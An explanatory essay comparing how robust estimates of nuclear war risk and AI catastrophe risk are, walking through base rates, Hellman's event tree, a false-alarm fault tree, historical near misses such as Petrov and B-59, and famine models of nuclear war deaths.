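# How reliable are estimates of nuclear war risk and AI risk?

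## What makes a risk estimate robust

Nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) appear on most lists of things that could kill a large share of humanity. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, when the United States used them to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and nine states now have them. AI catastrophe is less clearly defined, and includes both people using AI to cause mass death, for instance with an engineered disease, and AI systems becoming too capable for their makers to control. Researchers estimate the probability of both risks, and governments, donors and people choosing a career use those estimates to decide where to put money and effort.

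Many people who make that choice consider the nuclear estimates firmer. Nuclear estimates draw on known physics, decades of strategic study, and recorded crises, accidents and false alarms that might have led to nuclear use but did not. AI estimates draw largely on arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report by the American policy research institute RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, compared six global threats. It found little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling for AI. On nuclear war, it concluded that scientists understand the direct effects of the weapons well and have studied the indirect effects more than those of many other global risks. In a discussion of *If you leave 1,000 − 10,000 humans alive* on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where donors and researchers debate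 which causes to fund, one commenter argued that nuclear work may deserve more money because nuclear risks exist and AI risk is much more speculative.

Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, called both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war highly uncertain and described the existing likelihood estimates as largely intuition.

The dispute matters to a donor whose best guess is that a million dollars would do equal good in either field, and to a researcher with the same guess about a decade of work. A weakly founded estimate is more likely to be wrong, and anyone who always picks the cause that looks best will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. Some people also prefer known odds to unknown ones even when the options otherwise look equally good, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

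### Probability as a degree of belief

We can't repeat the century many times to measure how often nuclear war occurs. An estimate of such a risk is therefore a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly a particular person with particular evidence expects the event. The estimate can be a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) interprets "between 25% and 50%" to mean that the event is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips, and at most as likely as getting heads in one flip.

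A risk estimate can rest on induction, deduction or the forecaster's judgment. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, illustrates induction with car insurance. An insurer takes a set of similar drivers (the reference class) and counts how often they crashed (the base rate). Deduction starts from a trusted model of how the event comes about. Asteroid forecasts combine the two. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to work out how often large ones should occur. Where neither method is available, forecasters have only their judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI extinction estimates as guesses of this sort.

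They make an exception for asteroids because an asteroid belongs to a purely physical system. A leader's decision to launch a nuclear weapon isn't part of such a system, so some of the same complaint they make about AI risk estimates applies to nuclear war too. Judgments also vary in quality, since two people can state the same probability with very different amounts of evidence behind it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and the other has never been tossed. A sensible person gives heads a probability of 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads four times in a row, the probability of heads on the next toss rises from 50% (51/102) to 52% (55/106) for the tested coin, but from 50% (1/2) to 83% (5/6) for the untested one. These figures come from Laplace's rule of succession,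 (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), which applies to someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely.

An estimate is robust if it would change little under another reasonable method, another set of experts or new evidence. The 50% for the tested coin is robust, unlike the 50% for the untested coin. Philosophers use "resilience" to mean stability under new evidence alone. The EA Forum's *Credal resilience* notes that information is usually worth more where resilience is low. A shaky estimate can therefore be a reason to fund research on a risk, even for a donor who would not yet act on the estimate.

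### A die with three hidden faces

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of estimating the chance that a six-sided die will land on a star after seeing only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. With a small extension, the example can be used to distinguish the kinds of uncertainty that affect both nuclear and AI risk estimates.

If you can see all six faces of a die and one has a star, you do not know how a roll will come out, but you know that the chance of a star is 1/6. If three faces are hidden and one of the visible faces has a star, you do not know the probability either. It is 1/6 if no hidden face has a star and 4/6 if all three do. Uncertainty about the probability itself is called ambiguity.

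Ambiguity can come from parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into a model whose structure you accept. If you accept that the die is fair and will be rolled once, the only thing you don't know is the number of starred faces, k. It lies between 1 and 4, and the chance of rolling a star is k/6. You can still settle on a single figure. A third of the visible faces have stars, so if the hidden faces follow the same pattern, you should expect 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2 stars and a chance of 1/3, which is Lohn's answer. Another player might think each hidden face is as likely to be starred as blank, expect 2.5 stars and answer 5/12, or about 42%. Neither answer is robust, because the players disagree and neither has made a mistake.

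Ambiguity can also come from model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model or argument behind an estimate is sound. The die may be loaded, for example, or its owner may swap it for another before the roll. This is the more serious of the two problems, because the range from 1/6 to 4/6 depends on the model's assumption that all six faces are equally likely. If the die is loaded, the true chance could lie outside that range.

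During the Covid-19 pandemic, epidemiologists ran their models under various assumptions and got a range of curves for infections and deaths. Nguyen (2024), in *Confidence in Covid-19 models*, warned against giving policymakers the raw curves as if they were forecasts. A range produced by varying a model's inputs doesn't account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

Scholars classify uncertainty in slightly different ways. *Don't know, can't know* (Spiegelhalter and Riesch, 2011) places uncertainty about events, parameters and the choice of model inside the modeling exercise, and adds two levels outside it for the flaws that modelers acknowledge and the flaws they don't know about. *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023) likewise distinguishes doubt about which of several models to use from the worry that none of them is right, though model uncertainty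 in the broad sense covers both.

A nuclear forecast can be uncertain about a parameter, such as the number of serious crises per decade, or about the model itself, such as whether Cold War crises are any guide to crises among today's nuclear powers. In AI forecasting, the chance that developers will build systems able to overpower humanity is a parameter, and the argument that uses it may also have left out some way for things to go right or wrong. Lohn holds that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, although experiments on existing systems have begun to shift the balance. But Willis and colleagues chose nuclear war as their example of an event whose true probability nobody can know.

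### Chance, harm and the effect of work

A donor comparing the two causes needs more than the chance of disaster. Write p for the chance of the event and H for the harm if it happens, so that the expected harm is p × H. An extra unit of work, say one researcher's year, lowers the chance by Δp and the harm by ΔH. For small changes, the expected harm that the work prevents is about

H × Δp + p × ΔH.

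The donor therefore has to estimate the chance, the harm, and how much either would change with extra work. A good estimate of one may not help with the others. Astronomers have a decent estimate of how often a dinosaur-killing asteroid hits the Earth, but the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether humanity would deflect one.

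Some of the harms of nuclear war are better understood than others, and Scouras traces this to what Cold War planners needed. They wanted to be sure that a weapon would destroy its target, so the United States concentrated its research on air blast, cratering and ground shock. It gave less attention to fire, which is hard to predict, and never prioritized studying what happens to a society when its water, power and transport fail.

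Estimates of how much work to reduce risk would help are less robust, because experts dispute even the direction of the effect. Smaller arsenals would reduce the harm of the largest possible war, but if fear of that war keeps leaders from starting a smaller one, cuts could also make war more likely. In the formula, ΔH is then positive and Δp negative, so the sum can be positive or negative. Scouras concludes that for many proposed measures, analysts often do not know whether the net effect would be good or bad.

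Well-understood physics cannot make up for uncertainty about how much the work helps. If a donor knows the harm to within a factor of 2 but the effect of the work only to within a factor of 100, the donor knows the value of the work to within a factor of 100 at best. Nuclear work does have one advantage, which is that a donor can try to reduce the harm (H) as well as the probability (p). In 2024, Willis and colleagues listed ways to help survivors of a nuclear war, such as stockpiling food and medicine. In the corresponding entry for AI, they wrote that response and recovery measures were not applicable because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

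### The ladder of outcomes

People who speak of "nuclear risk" may mean anything from the use of a single bomb to human extinction, so it helps to list the possible outcomes in order of severity.

| Rung | Threshold | Past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | One detonation in an attack | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 10 million deaths | One published threshold for a global catastrophic risk | The 1918–1920 influenza pandemic, several wars and famines; none from nuclear weapons or AI |
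| Catastrophe | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years | None in modern times |
| Extinction | No survivors | None |

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which the survivors never rebuild.

Each rung is harder to estimate than the one below, because the forecaster has to add another step. For nuclear war,

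P(extinction) = P(use) × P(10 million deaths, given use) × P(catastrophe, given 10 million deaths) × P(extinction, given catastrophe).

History provides some evidence about the first term and less about each later one, and errors in the terms multiply. An estimate can easily be reliable for less severe outcomes and worthless for more severe ones. titotal uses terrorism as an example. Researchers compiled more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law across three orders of magnitude. That is excellent data for attacks of the sizes they had seen. titotal then extended the curve by another seven orders of magnitude, to the whole human population, and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack over the next 50 years. If the curve bent slightly downward, that figure would fall a thousandfold or more, and its slope had varied a good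 deal within the 50 years of data.

Estimates of nuclear risk are also weak for the most severe outcomes. Willis and colleagues have low confidence in anyone's understanding of how any kind of catastrophe would lead to the collapse of civilization or to extinction. They write that ecological damage from a nuclear war could result in extinction. Scouras, whose review had much the same physics to work from, sees no credible scenario in which humans fail to survive and repopulate the Earth.

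The common claim gets much of its appeal from comparing risks on different rungs of severity. When the forum commenter says that nuclear risks exist, the evidence is the arsenals and the two ruined cities, which bear on nuclear use, but "AI risk" in the same sentence usually means extinction or something close to it. Hundreds of leading figures in AI made a similar comparison in May 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement also compares an outcome, extinction, with an event, nuclear war, that might stop at any rung. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's center for international security, objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack.

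A comparison of nuclear and AI risk should use the same level of severity for both. At 10 million deaths, nuclear estimates have a real advantage, because weapons physics and population maps give a fair idea of what an attack on large cities would do. For extinction, neither risk has a past case to draw on, and the physics of blast is little help. The level that matters most depends on the donor. Someone who mainly wants to protect people now alive will care most about intermediate levels of severity, while someone who gives great weight to future generations will care most about extinction.

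### Precise numbers and low numbers

The terrorism figure is also a reason to be wary of precise estimates, since anyone can state a single number or a narrow range. Precision is still useful, because a vague phrase such as "fairly unlikely" loses information. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that a forecaster whose best guess is 0.37 should say 0.37 and add how far the figure might move, for instance by a factor of 2 after another hour's thought.

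A precise probability can mislead if readers do not know how much evidence supports it. Lohn splits an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An expert with 25% certainty that it will happen, 75% that it will not, and no ignorance would state a probability of 25%. An expert with 0.1% certainty that it will happen, 0.3% that it will not, and 99.6% ignorance could state the same probability, because the ratio between the two certainties is still one to three. Agreement among experts does not solve this problem if they did not reach their numbers independently. titotal describes how a prominent thinker's offhand 5% can become the moderate consensus as others defer to it. Such a group can agree closely on a figure that other experts would reject.

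The robustness of an estimate is also unrelated to the size of the risk. Willis and colleagues estimate that asteroids about three kilometers across hit Earth roughly once every 10 million years, which is a chance of 1 in 100,000 per century. This estimate is robust because it is based on the geological record and telescope surveys, but the risk is very low. A donor looking for large risks to reduce would be mistaken to prioritize asteroids just because their odds are well known.

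The opposite mistake is to treat ignorance as a reason for a high number. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Still, a poorly understood risk shouldn't be rounded down to zero. Willis and colleagues write that low confidence "is not a proxy for low probability"; it means that the current understanding could easily change. If the estimated chance of extinction from nuclear war turned out to be both robust and tiny, donors who care most about extinction would have good reason to move their money elsewhere.

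## Estimating the chance of nuclear war from history and event trees

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The simplest way to estimate the chance of nuclear war is to treat each year since then as a trial that could have ended in nuclear use. The 81 years from 1946 to 2026 give a base rate of zero. Almost nobody believes the chance is zero, so analysts need a rule for estimating a probability from a record with no events.

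### The base rate

The usual choice is Laplace's rule, which also gave the odds for the two coins. It gives (0 + 1) / (81 + 2), or about 1.2% a year. Laplace's rule starts by treating every probability as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative, puts more weight on probabilities near 0% and 100%. It adds half an event where Laplace's rule adds a whole one, so the estimate becomes 0.5 / (81 + 1), or about 0.6% a year.

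Another approach is to calculate how high the yearly chance of nuclear war could be before 81 years without one would be surprising. If the yearly chance is p, the probability of 81 years without a nuclear war is (1 − p)^81, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.6%. Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper bound. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of years, gives 3.7%.

| Method | Chance of nuclear use per year | Chance over 20 years |
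|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | 12% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 22% |
| 95% upper bound | 3.6% | 52% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − p)^20, which assumes that the yearly chance stays the same.

The true range is wider than the table shows, because the record barely limits how low the yearly chance could be. Someone who starts from Laplace's prior should be 90% confident that the yearly chance lies between 0.06% and 3.6%, which is 1% to 52% over 20 years. With the Jeffreys prior, the lower end drops to about 0.002% a year, a 25-fold difference that comes entirely from an assumption made before looking at any evidence. The record is strong evidence against a yearly chance of 10%, but it can't distinguish 0.1% from 0.001%, because 81 years without nuclear war would be 92% likely at the higher rate and 99.9% likely at the lower one.

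### Which years to count

Starting the count in 1946 leaves out the only nuclear war. Adding 1945 as a year with an event doubles Laplace's estimate to 2/84, or 2.4%. A good reason to leave 1945 out is that the United States attacked an enemy that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the same reasoning favors starting even later than 1946. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021), Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955.

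It is also unclear whether the Cold War and the present belong in one reference class. The National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, describe how much has changed in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The world has over 80% fewer nuclear weapons than at the Cold War peak. But Russia threatened nuclear use during its invasion of Ukraine, and nearly all contact between American and Russian officers, legislators and nuclear scientists has stopped. China appears to be building hundreds of missile silos, and no treaty limits its arsenal. India and Pakistan have fought four wars since independence, and in March 2022 a malfunction during maintenance sent an Indian missile into Pakistan. The National Academies could not tell whether the overall risk was rising or falling, but judged that the uncertainty had grown.

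An analyst who thinks the Cold War is a poor guide could count only the 35 years from 1992 to 2026. Laplace's rule then gives 1/37, or 2.7% a year. This more than doubles the estimate, even though it leaves out the decades that most people consider more dangerous. The estimate rises only because a shorter record without nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety, which leaves it closer to the 50% that Laplace's rule starts from.

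The risk also varies from year to year. Hellman believes that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10% of all the risk between 1955 and 2021, although it made up only 0.13% of the time. He still uses a constant yearly rate for the future, because nobody knows when the next such month will come. A constant rate is harder to defend once a dangerous period has begun. In October 2022, Hellman's *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* compared the risk before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-shot revolver, that is a rise from about 1% a year to 17%. Under Laplace's rule, the estimate would have fallen slightly over the same months, because they passed without nuclear use.

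### Hellman's event tree

An analyst can also split the path to war into steps and estimate the probability of each, rather than counting years. An event tree starts with a trigger and works forward through the possible consequences, with a probability at every branch. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The National Academies trace the use of both in nuclear engineering to a 1975 study of reactor safety.

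Hellman published an event tree for nuclear war in 2008, and *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012) explains it for students. To keep the task manageable for one person, he considered only one kind of trigger, an event that could lead to a crisis over Cuba.

| Step | Estimate | Basis | Chance per year so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a Cuban crisis | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years | 6% |
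| It becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did | 2% |
| The crisis leads to nuclear use | 10–50% | Judgment | 0.2–1% |
| Nuclear use leads to full-scale war | 10–50% | Judgment | 0.02–0.5% |

The three events were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, which led to the 1962 Cuban missile crisis; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and the American plan for missile defenses in Eastern Europe. The final range over 20 years is 0.4% to 10%.

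The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, and all of the spread comes from the two steps that rest on judgment. For the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use, Hellman relied on estimates from people who took part in handling the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even," while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1 in 100. Hellman set Bundy's figure aside because Bundy did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a fair reason to raise Bundy's number, but Kennedy did not know either, and he may have been thinking of any war with the Soviet Union, nuclear or not. Including Bundy's 1% lowers the bottom of the final range tenfold, to 0.002% a year.

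Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every cause of war except a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. But if his judgments in the last two steps are too high, the result may not be a lower bound. With Bundy's lower figure, the omitted causes would have to add a lot of risk to bring the total up to Hellman's result.

Hellman's 2021 chapter uses a simpler method. He rules out a yearly chance of 10% or more because the world had by then survived 66 years of deterrence. This upper limit is solid, since at 10% a year the chance of going 66 years without nuclear war is about 1 in 1,000. He also rules out 0.1% or less. One Cuban-scale crisis in 66 years implies about 15 in a thousand years, and he thinks at least one of those would probably end in nuclear war. The only power of ten between these limits is 1% a year, which he takes to cover anything from a third of a percent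 to 3%. The lower limit depends on the same disputed judgment as before, how likely a crisis is to end in nuclear war. Fifteen crises have a 79% chance of producing at least one nuclear war if the chance for each is 10%, but only a 14% chance if it is Bundy's 1%. The National Academies include this kind of bounding in their list of methods, but note that analysts have not yet tested it widely.

Hellman's 1% also refers to a major nuclear war, whereas the 1.2% from Laplace's rule covers any use of nuclear weapons. The similarity of the two figures therefore doesn't confirm either one. They could both be right only if most nuclear attacks grew into large wars.

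### A fault tree for false alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modeled only inadvertent war, but in more detail. In such a war, the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires what its leaders believe is a counterattack.

The American warning system handles an alarm in stages. When satellites or radar pick up something that looks like a missile launch, operators hold a Missile Display Conference to check it. If a different type of sensor also detects it, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they have high confidence in the threat, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide whether to launch. According to the records that Barrett and colleagues used, from 1977 to 1983 operators held 999 Missile Display Conferences, six Threat Assessment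 Conferences and no Missile Attack Conferences.

The model turns such counts into a yearly rate of war. Where several conditions must all hold (an AND in the tree), their probabilities multiply. Where any one of several events would be enough (an OR), their rates add:

rate of inadvertent war = Σᵢ (rate of alarm type i) × (product of the chances of every further condition it needs).

One branch, for example, requires a false alarm that two types of sensor seem to confirm, escalation of that alarm to the president's level, and a decision to launch. A crisis adds a branch in which a single unexplained signal may be enough. A nuclear terrorist attack that looked like a Russian or American strike is another possible trigger, but it added little to the total.

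Barrett and colleagues gave most inputs a range. They set the yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis between 0% and 6%, with 2%, a figure from Hellman, as the most likely value. They assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They then had a computer draw 10,000 combinations of inputs and calculate the risk for each.

Some steps in the tree have never happened, so the paper estimated their probabilities as Laplace did. For a failure that has not occurred in n opportunities, it used the probability distribution (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, whose average is 1/(n + 2). Only one known alarm had reached a national leader as a possible reason to launch. In 1995, Russia's warning system picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that resembled an American missile fired from a submarine, and Russia's leaders decided not to respond. Applied to this one case, the formula gives an average launch probability of one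 in three, so the model's most important step depends on a single event and a starting assumption about the probability.

The authors ran two versions, because they did not know whether a leader would ever believe an alarm when relations were calm.

| Assumption about calm periods | Median per year | Mean per year | 90% interval per year | Median over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02–7% | 17% |
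| Leaders would launch only during a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001–5% | 6% |

The top of the interval is 350 times the bottom in one version and 5,000 times in the other. The intervals reflect only uncertainty about the model's parameters. Both versions assume that the Soviet or Russian warning system is equivalent to the American one. They also use alarm rates that were already three decades old, because the command that runs the American system had stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. The paper advises readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to particular values. It also checks the model against history, but 37 years without an inadvertent war could rule out only yearly chances above 8%.

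Halving the assumed number of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk. With fewer alarms, there is less evidence that operators catch them, so the model assigns a higher probability to each one getting through. That increase comes from uncertainty about the operators' reliability. Nobody has shown that having fewer false alarms makes a real warning system less reliable.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If each took its forces off high alert half of the time without the other being able to tell when, the median risk would fall to 0.5%. An error in the rate of false alarms, for example, affects the estimates both before and after a policy change, so it partly cancels out of their ratio.

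### A fuller model without a number

Two of the same researchers later tried to cover all the ways a nuclear war could start. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 scenarios in two main groups, those where a state knowingly strikes first and those where it strikes first in the mistaken belief that it is retaliating. The scenarios include escalation from conventional wars and from crises short of war, and accidental and unauthorized explosions that a government misreads. The paper also lists 60 historical incidents that might have turned into nuclear war.

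Even so, Baum and colleagues gave no probability. To estimate one from the incidents, they would have had to judge how close each came to war, and historians disagree about that. They expected any figure to involve a lot of guesswork and be "quite mistaken."

Their decision points to a tradeoff in every model of this kind. A small tree leaves out causes of war, so its total may be too low, and its interval does not account for the omission. Adding the missing branches reduces this model uncertainty, but each new branch needs probabilities for which there is little or no data. Hellman, like Barrett and colleagues, could produce numbers partly because the model left out many of these branches.

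### Two near misses

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were tense. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command center outside Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a malfunction, because he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellites, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as roughly equal to an American Threat Assessment Conference that went no further.

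The other incident happened on October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers were dropping practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The American crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US government had explained its signaling procedure to the Soviet government only after the crisis began, and Hellman suspects that the explanation never reached the submarine, which was keeping radio silence. The temperature on board had passed 120 degrees Fahrenheit, and the submarine's crew believed they were under attack.

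Accounts differ on what happened next. In one reported by Baum and colleagues, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another they report, Arkhipov helped to calm Savitsky down, but the submarine never came close to firing. Hellman suggests that, if the more alarming reports are correct, the chance of the torpedo being used was around 25%, because one of the two officers wanted to use it. This estimate is based on only two people, and the milder account casts doubt on whether either of them wanted to fire.

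### Luck or safeguards

Researchers also disagree about how close the incidents as a whole came to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues note that Patricia Lewis and others argued in a 2014 study that many came quite close, while Bruno Tertrais argued in a 2017 paper that none had since the Second World War.

People who think the world was lucky can point to how much depended on individuals. A different duty officer might have reported the 1983 alarm to his superiors as genuine. Hellman compares nuclear near misses to tire failures on the Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The Concorde had no fatal crash until July 2000, and anyone counting only crashes would have called it the safest airliner in the world. But its tires had failed at between 10 and 100 times the rate on slower jets, and more than 10% of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. In July 2000 a burst tire punctured a tank, the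 fuel caught fire and the plane crashed.

The comparison has limits. Engineers could have estimated the later steps of the Concorde accident from fires on other aircraft, but there is no other set of nuclear-armed rivals to study. Hellman himself notes that crises vary by degree, unlike a pump in a power plant, which either works or fails, and that it is often hard to tell which of two crises was more dangerous.

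People who credit the safeguards can reply that the near misses ended safely because of them. Command systems require several sensors and several people to agree because any one may be wrong. On this view, Petrov's doubts and the missing radar confirmation in 1983 were examples of the system working as designed. The American figures support this reading, since operators stopped 993 of 999 alarms at the earliest stage and the other six at the next. *A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) likewise describes an impressive safety record for nuclear weapons and gradually improving protocols, but warns that the risk of a catastrophic incident can never be zero.

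But the American figures come from a period with nothing as serious as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the checks become weaker in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues cite the security scholar Bruce Blair, who found that the American warning command gave political intelligence about the other side's intentions as much weight as satellites or radar. Any two of the three were enough for high confidence in an attack. At a time of high tension, intelligence would already indicate an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. Leaders would also be more willing to believe the warning. Therefore, 999 successful checks in calmer years are poor evidence of how the system would perform in another crisis like that of 1962.

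The estimated risk depends heavily on whether one credits luck or safeguards for the fact that past incidents did not lead to nuclear war. If only five incidents between 1946 and 2017 were serious enough to count, someone who credits luck might say that each had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war. That makes 0.5 expected wars in 72 years, or a risk of about 0.7% a year and 13% over 20 years. Someone who credits safeguards might say that each had a 0.1% chance, which gives a risk of 0.007% a year and 0.14% over 20 years.

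The absence of war favors the safeguards reading over the luck reading by less than two to one, although their risk estimates differ by a factor of 100. The chance of getting through all five incidents without war is 59% if each carried a 10% risk, as in the luck reading, and 99.5% if each carried a 0.1% risk. Someone who began with equal confidence in both readings would still give the luck reading a probability of about 37% and expect a yearly risk of roughly 0.26%, nearly all of it from the chance that the luck reading is right.

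Finding more near misses improves the estimate only if someone can judge, on other grounds, how close each one came to war. For example, the 2018 list has 60 incidents over 72 years, none of which led to nuclear war. Laplace's rule then gives each incident a 1/62 chance of leading to war, which at 60/72 incidents a year comes to 1.3% a year. Applying the rule directly to 72 years without nuclear war gives 1/74, which is also about 1.3%.

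New archival evidence can change those judgments, so estimates based on near misses are not robust. Americans learned about the battlefield weapons on Cuba in 1992 and about the nuclear torpedoes only in 2002. Both discoveries made the 1962 crisis look more dangerous than most of Kennedy's advisers had believed. Similar secrets may remain in the archives of China, India, Pakistan or North Korea, whose near misses are less well documented. A count of public incidents is therefore probably too low, but the incidents it misses may have been less dangerous than the famous ones.

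### Whether survivors see too few disasters

Another objection is that the record without a nuclear war may be misleading because only survivors can examine it. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Philosophers call this effect the anthropic shadow, and it would make estimates based on the past too low.

The argument's strength depends on how many people would survive a nuclear war. If the yearly chance of one since 1946 had been about 0.85%, a war by now would have been as likely as not. But if any nuclear war would have killed everyone, all observers would see a record without one, however high the risk had been, so the record would be no evidence of safety.

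If a war would have killed 10% of humanity, the threshold for a catastrophe, then for every 100 people alive in a history without the war, 90 would be alive in a history with it. About 53% of these people (100 out of 190) would see a record without war, compared with 50% if the war had killed nobody. A war that killed half of humanity would raise the share to 67%. These corrections are small next to the hundredfold disagreement over near misses. The use of a single weapon would require almost no correction, since nearly everyone would survive it.

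The argument therefore matters mainly for estimates of extinction. It affects those estimates only to the extent that a nuclear war could kill everyone, which Scouras does not find credible.

### What the National Academies concluded

In 2008 Hellman called for leading scientific bodies to estimate how often nuclear deterrence would fail. *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021) describes how that proposal eventually led Congress to order a study from the National Academies. The committee's task was to examine the methods for making such an estimate, not to make one.

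In its 2023 report, a National Academies committee named seven classes of scenario that could lead to nuclear war: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorized and misinformed. Barrett and colleagues' fault tree deals almost entirely with the misinformed kind. The committee concluded that past cases are too rare to provide much direct evidence about the probability of nuclear war, and that the many possible paths to it depend on one another. It found that analysts often have only expert opinion to rely on for some parts of the problem. It considered the policy relevance of an overall risk figure unclear because the figure would be so uncertain.

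The National Academies committee was more positive about narrower questions, such as how reliable a detector is or which of two measures would reduce risk more. It wrote that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones. Relative estimates help a donor choosing between two nuclear projects more than one choosing between nuclear work and AI work, because the second choice requires the absolute chance of nuclear war, the figure the committee trusted least.

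The committee then spent seven months in classified meetings studying what the US government does in practice. It published its public findings in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024). For nuclear war, officials mostly described assessments based on intelligence, war games, and attempts to reconstruct how an adversary makes decisions. The committee named probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that includes event trees and fault trees, in its list for nuclear terrorism but not in its list for nuclear war. RAND had earlier found no sign that the United States had a consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. The 2024 report recommended telling the officials who make nuclear policy how such methods could help them. Like the 2023 report, it gave no probability of its own.

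## Modelling how many people a nuclear war would kill

Scientists may know what a nuclear war would do even if nobody can say how likely one is. People who say that nuclear estimates rest on known physics mostly mean estimates of this harm. They are right about the explosions themselves, but the claim gets weaker at each later step of the modelling, and in the largest estimates most of the deaths come from the effects modelled in those later steps.

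### Explosions and famine

A nuclear weapon kills immediately through blast, heat and a burst of radiation. Researchers have measured all three, in the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and in weapons tests, and their models can reproduce some of the measurements. For example, a 1977 US government handbook lists the cloud height for a 15-kiloton explosion, about the size of the Hiroshima explosion, as 10 to 13 kilometers. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) reports that a simulation at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, gave 13 kilometers.

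Researchers estimate direct deaths by comparing the area each weapon would destroy with a map of where people live. Most modern work on the wider effects comes from one group of scientists centered on Rutgers University and the University of Colorado. The table shows six hypothetical wars from a 2022 famine study by Lili Xia and others in the group. The first five are between India and Pakistan. The last involves attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany.

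| Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | Soot in the upper atmosphere (million tonnes) | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 5 | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 16 | 926 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 27 | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 37 | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 47 | 2.5 billion |
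| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 150 | 5.3 billion |

The explosions alone do not kill 10% of humanity, the threshold for a catastrophe, in any of these wars. They kill about 5% in the largest war. Famine deaths pass the threshold in every war but the smallest.

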